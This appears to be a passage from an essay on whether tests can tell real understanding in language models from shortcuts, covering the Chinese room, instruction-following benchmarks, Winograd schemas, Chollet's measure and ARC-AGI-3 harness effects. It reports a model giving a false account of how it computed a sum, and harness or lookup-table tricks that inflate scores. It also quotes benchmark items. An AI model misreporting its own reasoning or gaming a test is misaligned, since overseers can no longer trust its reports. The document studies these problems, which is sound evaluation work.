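His later examples are less convincing. He describes a computer that works out your responses by calculating the path of every particle in your body, and another that does it by simulating your neurons. He calls these machines arguably unintelligent but admits that he doesn't have the space to argue for this. The comparison with a toaster doesn't help much here, because what these machines do isn't simple.

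So the intuition seems trustworthy for tables that could exist, though much less so for tables that couldn't. Testers only have to deal with tables that could exist.

### Searle's Chinese room

The assistant who matches the shapes of words resembles the man in a thought experiment from *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980). An English speaker in a room receives questions in Chinese and uses a rulebook in English to choose which Chinese symbols to send back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since the man does everything a computer would do, Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

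This is Turing's human computer with a different book, but Searle draws the opposite conclusion to Turing's. His claim is also broader than Block's, because his rules can involve calculation as well as looking things up. The rulebook might therefore be small enough to exist, so the arithmetic about atoms doesn't affect his argument.

According to the best-known answer, the *systems reply*, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a larger system that also includes the rulebook and his notes. Perhaps the whole system understands, just as a person can understand Chinese even though no single neuron does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the symbols meant.

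Levesque's addition example makes this answer less convincing, since a man who has memorised a method for adding does seem able to add. A defender of Searle could say that Chinese is different because its symbols refer to things such as boilers and tenants, but the rules only connect symbols with other symbols. Philosophers haven't settled this.

The Chinese room shows that a tester can infer little about a whole system from the fact that one part of it blindly follows rules. A computer's control unit understands nothing, whether the computer runs a table with 541 rows or a large language model. To tell those two apart, someone has to look at the rules or ask new questions.

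### What this means for a test score

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, defends applying Turing's approach to language models. He accepts that these models may not be intelligent, but argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take them to be intelligent. He compares the Turing test to a cooking competition, where the result depends on the judges' tastes as well as on the food. The judge has access only to the output. Rapaport adds that we decide people are intelligent without first studying their neurons.

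Rapaport distinguishes between credulous and incredulous judges. Someone who reads and accepts the AI summary above a list of search results has acted as a credulous judge, probably without noticing. An incredulous judge knows what to look for and probes for weaknesses. Rapaport thinks language models have clearly convinced the credulous public that they are intelligent, but generally not incredulous judges. In his view, the method matters only if the output falls short.

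Turing thought a judge could learn a lot by asking follow-up questions, as examiners do to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In one of his invented conversations, the interrogator asks why a line of a sonnet says "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", and the machine answers, "It wouldn't scan."

Rapaport is wary of trusting such explanations from language models. In one example he discusses, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns for the mathematician Vera T. Sós in a translation. ChatGPT answered that Vera is a woman's name. That is a good reason to use female pronouns, but it may not describe how the program arrived at them. The explanation is also output from the program, and a judge can decide whether it is sensible without learning much about the process behind it.

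These positions give quite different readings of the same score.

| Position | What a high score on a fixed, published test supports | What would support more |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's, as Rapaport defends it | The output satisfied this judge | A more suspicious judge |
| Shieber's | Little by itself, since a small table could get the score | Long and unpredictable questioning of a system with limited memory |
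| Block's | Some evidence of intelligence, which a look inside could overturn | Knowledge of how the system processes the questions |
| Searle's | The program is useful | No test of behaviour would be enough |

The disagreement between Turing and Block is smaller in practice than it looks. Block's machine replies sensibly to *every* possible message. If two assistants would reply equally well to anything the tenants wrote, the manager could hire either, and Rapaport would be right that she needn't ask how they do it. But no finite set of tests can establish that they would, so the method matters even if she cares only about how they will answer the next message. An assistant who reads the messages will probably cope with one about a flood, while one who works from templates may reply with the boiler letter.

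The same is true of factoring. Suppose three people all answer 83 × 97 when asked to factor 8,051, and the next number is 8,633. The person who copied the first answer from a list can't factor 8,633 unless it is also on the list. The person who tries the primes in order will find a factor at the twenty-fourth prime, 89. The person who thought of squares may notice that 8,633 is $93^2-4^2$.

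## Which tests can tell understanding from a shortcut?

You can expose someone who copied the factors of a number from a list by giving them a new number to factor. People who test language models have tried to catch shortcuts in the same way, by changing the instruction while keeping everything else the same, writing questions that known tricks can't answer, using tasks nobody has seen, and comparing scores across several tests. Each method has caught some shortcuts, but there are ways around all of them.

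### The same input with a different instruction

Suppose the manager suspects that her assistant sends the boiler letter whenever he sees the word "boiler". She can give him a message he has already answered, but with a new instruction, such as "List three questions for the engineer." If he sends the letter again, he has recognised the message and ignored the instruction. This test changes the answer's purpose, so it is a bigger change than most of Dong and colleagues' rewordings or IFBench's new constraints.

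*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) compared how people and the language models of the time responded to irrelevant or deliberately misleading instructions. Say the usual task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. An irrelevant instruction might be a remark about the weather, and a misleading one might ask whether the second sentence is grammatical. Both people and models ignored irrelevant instructions and did the usual task well. A model's success with an irrelevant instruction is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't understand instructions. But when the instructions were misleading, only the people followed them.

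*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on instructions that conflict with habits from their training. The benchmark has 1,012 questions of eight types, and half the questions are in English and half in Chinese. One instruction is to answer ten easy questions and get only five right. In another question, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the options for their total over 20 days are 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519. The total is 1,520, so a good response points out that none of the options is correct.

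OpenAI's o3, at its high setting, scored highest in English, at 75.7%, and the smallest non-reasoning Qwen3 model scored lowest, at 30.4%. Newer models may well do better, but the differences between types of instruction are still informative. On deliberately wrong answers in English, o3-mini scored 93.9% and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero. The version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering scored 54.2% overall, compared with 40.3% for the version that doesn't. On the flawed questions, however, the reasoning version scored only 5.9% and the other scored 34.8%. Reasoning helped the model break some habits, but apparently it still tended to choose one of the options when a question was flawed.

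A low score doesn't always mean that a model misunderstood. Developers train models to avoid stating falsehoods, so a model might understand a request for wrong answers and still resist it. The scores also depend on grading by language models, whose agreement with human experts rose from 88% to 98% after the researchers picked the best judge for each type of question and improved its prompt.

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, measured more directly how often a model falls back on the usual task. They gave five sizes of Qwen3.5 the same questions with a normal instruction and a conflicting one. The conflicting instruction was to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to a sum. If *y* is the usual correct answer, and $\hat y^{s}$ and $\hat y^{ns}$ are the model's answers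 under the normal and conflicting instructions, their failure rate is

$$\text{IFFR}=P(\hat y^{ns}=y \mid \hat y^{s}=y)$$

They take the questions the model got right under the normal instruction and count how often it gave the same answer when told not to. The table shows this rate for one dataset of each kind, averaged over three wordings of the instruction.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Reading comprehension | Film reviews | Arithmetic |
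|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 | 80.7% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 | 25.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 | 4.2% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

The largest model mostly followed the instruction, and the smallest mostly answered as usual. But Farajidizaji and Raina overstate their case when they say that small models are competent at every task. The smallest one got only 8.7% of these arithmetic questions right under the normal instruction, about 16 of 180, so its 60.7% is based on very few answers. Wording also mattered a lot. For the 9-billion-parameter model on sentences from financial news, the failure rate averaged 57% across the three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points, so it must have obeyed some wordings and ignored others almost completely.

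The test conditions also made the task harder for small models. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning and, for the multiple-choice and sentiment questions, read the answer from the first token. A model therefore had to find the right answer and reverse it in a single step, so some failures may reflect limits on performance rather than understanding.

A program can also get a low failure rate without following the instruction. If it added correctly when asked normally but answered "7" whenever it was told to double the sum, it would almost never return the usual answer, so it would seem to obey. A stricter test would require the correct answer under the normal instruction and exactly twice that answer under the doubling instruction. Even then, a developer could train a model on doubling, opposites and wrong options until those became habits too.

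### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Levesque, who imagined the man with the addition book, wanted a test that would defeat tricks like ELIZA's. In 2011 he proposed one built from pairs of sentences such as these:

- "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big."
- "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small."

The question is what "it" refers to. People see at once that the answer is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Terry Winograd had used a similar pair in 1972, so Levesque and his colleagues Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern named the test the Winograd Schema Challenge.

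They wrote the questions to exclude particular tricks. The two nouns have to match in gender and number, so grammar doesn't settle the answer. Changing one word has to reverse the answer. The answer also shouldn't follow from which words usually go together. A question about a racing car that passes a school bus "because it was going so fast" breaks this rule, since a program could guess the car because racing cars and speed often appear together. Levesque wanted questions that nobody could answer by searching the web for such associations.

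A program that ignores the word that differs between the two sentences in a pair will give the same answer to both, so it gets exactly half of the answers right. If a pair counts only when both answers are correct, that program scores zero and a program that guesses at random scores 25%.

At first the test seemed very hard. In a 2016 competition, the best system scored 58% on 60 questions, and the main prize required 90%. In 2019, GPT-2 scored about 71% on the usual set of 273 questions. That same year, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues released WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar questions, and a model trained on it scored 90.1% on the 273. Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Morgenstern, later published a history, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, but they didn't think these systems had acquired common sense in general.

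The authors hadn't removed every association, which partly explains the result. Paul Trichelair and colleagues judged that 37 of the 273 questions contained one. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs and seldom trees, so the word "repaired" nearly gives the answer away. But 37 questions can't account for a score of 90%. The training sentences were a bigger factor, because they let a model learn many more subtle patterns than a person would think to check for.

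WinoGrande tried to automate that check by training simple classifiers on the questions and removing the ones that were too easy for them. This is better than relying on the question writers' judgement, but it only removes patterns that those classifiers can detect. A stronger model's score doesn't show whether it found other patterns or learned how trophies and suitcases work.

### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

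In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) proposes measuring how much training data and built-in knowledge a system needed to become good at a task. He argues that with enough of either, developers can bring a system to any level of skill at a fixed task. A person who plays chess well must have learned it with a general ability to learn, so the skill is evidence of that ability, whereas a chess program may owe its skill entirely to its programmers.

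Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and gives this formula:

$$I=\underset{T}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

The terms are as follows:

- *T* is a task within the chosen range of tasks, and Avg is the average over that range.
- $\omega_T$ is how much we value being able to do the task, which is a subjective choice.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as having solved it.
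- *C* is a curriculum, meaning the sequence of situations and feedback from which the system learns, and $p_C$ is its probability. The sum covers only curricula that bring the system up to the required skill.
- *P* stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already had at the start.
- *E* is experience, the relevant new information that it received while learning.
- *GD* is generalisation difficulty, which measures how far the solution goes beyond both what the system started with and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.

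The last three terms depend on algorithmic complexity, written *H*. The complexity of a program is the length of the shortest description that produces it. If *S* is the shortest program that solves the task and *A* is the system at the start, then

$$P=\frac{H(S)-H(S\mid A)}{H(S)}$$

where $H(S\mid A)$ is how much description *S* still needs once we have *A*. Experience measures in a similar way how much each new piece of data reduces what is left.

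Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with labelled points on a line. The point −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true", so the simplest rule is "true above zero". That rule fails if −0.1 turns out to be true. A longer program that stores the two original points and copies the label of the nearest one would get −0.1 right.

Invented figures for four ways of handling tenants' messages show how the fraction works. All four end up equally skilled.

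| Assistant | *P* | *E* | *GD* | *GD*/(*P* + *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick newcomer | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Slow newcomer | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Experienced letter-writer | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Complete lookup table | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table scores zero on Chollet's formula because it had nothing left to learn. Block reached the same verdict on his machine, but he objected to how it produces its answers. The formula also rates an experienced letter-writer below a beginner on this task because it measures learning rather than usefulness, although the manager would sensibly hire the experienced one.

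Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a rather different measure in 2007. They had collected about 70 definitions of intelligence, which they summarised as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. Their universal measure is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}$$

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect there, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments count for more. One with a 10-bit description has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit description.

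The sum covers every computable environment, so an agent can't do well with one narrow skill, and it loses reward while it works out which environment it is in. But the measure doesn't deduct anything for what the agent knew at the start. Two agents that behave identically get the same score, even if one learned its behaviour and the other had it built in. Chollet considers that difference essential. He also restricts the tasks to ones that people can learn, because he wants to measure human-like intelligence.

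Nobody can calculate either measure exactly, since no program can find the shortest description of every object. Chollet says that even quantifying a system's prior knowledge is generally impractical. He recommends using unfamiliar tasks, stating what knowledge they assume, and preventing practice on the test.

### Brute-force search on the first ARC

Chollet released the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to follow this advice. As in ARC-AGI-2, the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The rules rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and counting. Every puzzle is different, so a list of old answers doesn't help.

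A fairly simple method, brute-force search, still solved some of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the latest version of the benchmark, reports that 913 teams entered the first ARC competition in 2020 and that the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles this way. Its programmer had written a library of operations on grids. The program tried combinations of these operations until one turned every example input into its output, then applied that combination to the new grid.

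If a library has 100 operations, such as "rotate" and "keep the largest object", there are 100 million ways to chain four of them, and a computer can try them all quite quickly. The programmer supplied the insight by choosing the operations, so most of the intelligence was in *P*. The result also gave later scores a baseline, since a system that solved 20% of the puzzles might only have tried combinations in this way.

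Language models that reason at length have since done far better on ARC and its harder successor. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that training on similar puzzles explains some of this improvement, because a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. As evidence, it reports that when testers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC uses. So the model had seen plenty of ARC material, but we can't tell from this how much it helped.

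### Charging for moves

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment. To check that each game was new, the designers used a rough test based on algorithmic complexity. They asked whether one program could solve both the new game and an earlier one while being at most half as long as two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar.

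The score charges for experience by counting moves. If people complete a level in *h* moves and the system takes *a*, its score for that level is

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

The designers take *h* from roughly the median person among those who finished the level. A system that beats that person can score slightly above full marks for the level, up to a cap. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15.

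A system that finishes all five levels in twice as many moves as people need scores 25%. One that finishes only the first three, in the same number of moves as people, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. In official runs of leading models, the testers stop a system once it has used five times the median number of moves on a level, so the lowest score for finishing a level is 4%.

The limit on moves makes blind search nearly useless. If people need ten moves, a system gets only 50, and with five keys there are almost 10 million possible sequences of ten moves. The designers also ran programs that pressed buttons at random for a million steps, and required that these programs never beat a level after the first. They let random play succeed occasionally on first levels, which serve as tutorials. In one of these, the chance is 1 in 355.

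Slightly cleverer trial and error did better on an early preview of the benchmark. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best system on the preview, with a score of 12.58%, was StochasticGoose, an image-processing neural network trained by reinforcement learning. When the full benchmark came out, the best large language model, Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on its hidden games. Those games are different from the preview's and harder, so the scores don't prove that the small network was better, but they are a reason to be careful about assuming that a high score requires anything like a language model.

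The scoring penalizes moves in the game but, unlike Chollet's formula, ignores anything the system did before playing. A developer could therefore train a model on thousands of invented games without penalty. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the score also ignores the time a system spends reasoning and the code it runs on its own side. A system can therefore work out the rules from a few moves, build a copy of the game, and search the copy for a solution without adding to its move count. This is still search, but I hesitate to call it a shortcut, because working out the rules is most of what the test is meant to measure.

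People can also put their own intelligence into a *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. With a harness that researchers had built around a few of the public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with or without the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, also released a harness that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying recorded human moves from a lookup table with one entry per game.

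The foundation therefore takes official scores only from hidden games. It uses 55 of these to test models through their developers' servers. Most outside researchers can't use the hidden games. *Schema* (2026) presents a system that writes programs to model each game, but had to evaluate it on the public games, where a high score is weaker evidence.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the hidden games with the official Standard harness and 99.9% with the official Provider Adapter harness on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to what each harness preserves between moves. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from earlier moves and compresses the history when it gets too long.

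| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Under the Standard harness, a model keeps little beyond its notes from one move to the next. If the notes don't record what a button does, the model has to press it again, and that move counts against its score. This may also explain why Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. Without private reasoning, it perhaps did more of its thinking in the notes, which it kept.

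OpenAI had already complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and compressing the history tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol solved all six levels of one game where no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. The foundation had planned to report a single official score without any special harness, but it now reports results from both.

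Both figures are correct. People who take the test remember what they tried a minute ago, so I think 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do under similar conditions. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, so it is better for ranking them. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness.

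With the Provider Adapter at its maximum setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that even a system that could finish the games would need more moves than people. The models seem to perform in an almost all-or-nothing way, playing about as efficiently as people once they have worked out how a game functions. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

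Measuring efficiency in moves also leaves out how much a run costs. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the human testers earned about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it. Chollet lists computing and energy as other kinds of efficiency one could measure, and the comparison would look very different on those.

IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on the Arena rankings for the last week of November, lists the newer models GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. But Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, so a high ranking isn't evidence about how well a model learns unfamiliar games.

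### Comparing scores across tests

A single test can't show that its score depends on the ability it is named for. Psychologists therefore compare several tests to assess *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out the usual method in 1959. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (*convergent validity*) and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*).

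Suppose the manager gives 30 models three tests. A program marks how well the models follow constraints, tenants mark how well they follow requests, and a program marks a quiz on general knowledge. The correlations between scores might follow either of these invented patterns. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Pair of tests | Pattern A | Pattern B |
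|---|---|---|
| Constraints and requests | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Constraints and general knowledge | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Pattern A suggests that the first two tests measure a shared ability to follow instructions. In pattern B, the constraint test looks more like another quiz. Having people mark one instruction test and a program mark the other helps. If the same language model marked both, its bias toward long answers could make the scores agree even if the tests measured different things.

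Real benchmarks for the same ability can rank a model differently. IFEval and Inverse IFEval are both meant to measure instruction following, but the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B came fifth on the first and fifteenth on the second. At least one of the scores must depend on something besides a general ability to follow instructions.

High correlations can mislead too, because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Suppose constraint scores and request scores have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and correlations of 0.9 and 0.85 with model size. The correlation that remains after allowing for size is

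$$\frac{0.8-0.9\times0.85}{\sqrt{(1-0.9^2)(1-0.85^2)}}\approx0.15$$

Nearly all of the apparent agreement came from model size. This problem was central to Ryan Kearns's attempt in February 2026 to quantify construct validity using results from a large public leaderboard. He argued that the usual statistical methods for finding the abilities behind test scores often detect model size instead. Methods that predict scores from size ignore errors in the tests. His model includes size, underlying abilities and measurement error separately, and he reported that it predicted results on other benchmarks better than size-based methods did. Prediction is a good check, but someone still has to work out what ability a predictive factor represents.

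Benchmark authors rarely do this kind of work. For *Measuring What Matters* (Andrew Bean and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models, and many defined the ability they were testing in vague or disputed terms. The paper's recommendations include defining the ability, testing as little else as possible, analysing the errors and arguing explicitly that the test is valid.

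Testers need a theory of how abilities are related before they can decide which tests should agree. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called such a theory a *nomological network* in 1955, and in March 2026 the philosopher Timo Freiesleben argued that claims about the abilities of language models need one too. For instance, the theory might be that following an instruction requires reading it, keeping its parts in mind and checking the result. It would then predict that extra constraints lower the score, time to check raises it, and the subject of the request makes little difference. If the subject makes a big difference, either the theory or the test is wrong.

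The weakness is that nobody has a well-supported theory of this kind for language models. Researchers can borrow one from human psychology, where people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but the abilities of language models may not be related in the same way. A shortcut could also work on several tests at once. For example, scores would correlate across benchmarks that all reward the form of an answer, regardless of whether it fulfills the request.

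### Looking inside

Some researchers study how a network computes its answers instead of inferring this from scores. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, using about 30% of the possible pairs. At first it got those pairs right and most others wrong, as a lookup table would. Much later in training, it got nearly all the others right too. The researchers studied the network's internal values and found that it had learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle, a general method for this kind of addition. When they removed the parts that did this, its performance collapsed.

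Scores can't provide this kind of evidence. Before the change, the network had only memorised the training pairs, yet it would have scored full marks on a test made up of them. The researchers could also name the method the network used later and show that its answers depended on that method.

Large models are much harder to study. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced part of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1. So a model can give a sensible explanation that is wrong about how it got the answer, as Rapaport feared.

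Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 are somewhat better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. In the Standard harness, the notes are Astra's only memory of earlier moves, so it has to rely on them for anything it can't see on the screen. It recorded objects, positions and planned moves in a compact notation of its own. A tester could go further by changing a note, such as swapping the recorded effects of two buttons, and checking whether the next move changes to match.

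These tests can show whether a system has a general method or a store of answers, at least where researchers can follow the calculation. They would not convince Searle that the system understands, because he thinks no program understands anything just by running.

### Training for the test

One objection to all these tests is that developers can train for any fixed test. They can add reversed instructions to the training data, write 44,000 questions about pronouns, or generate millions of grid puzzles. They can also train for a whole set of tests that are supposed to agree. On this view, a new benchmark measures understanding only until developers start training for it.

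That is largely right about fixed questions, but tests that keep adding new tasks make shortcuts harder to build. A small lookup table is enough for IFEval, and a recording of human moves is enough for the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Neither works on a game written after the model's training, so the developer needs a method that covers games nobody has written yet.

Fresh tasks also cost the tester money. ARC Prize had ten people try each game, which comes to about $130 per game at the rate it paid them, before bonuses. That is less than half the cost of running Astra on one game, but it excludes the much larger job of designing the game. Keeping the games secret is also difficult, because testers who run a model on its developer's servers send the developer the games. Even the hidden set therefore slowly becomes less fresh.

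Training for a test can also be so extensive that the model gains a real ability instead of a shortcut. Suppose a developer trains a model on so many invented games that it can quickly learn any new game of the same kind. A high score would then accurately reflect its ability to learn such games, but would still be weak evidence that it could learn to answer tenants' letters as quickly.
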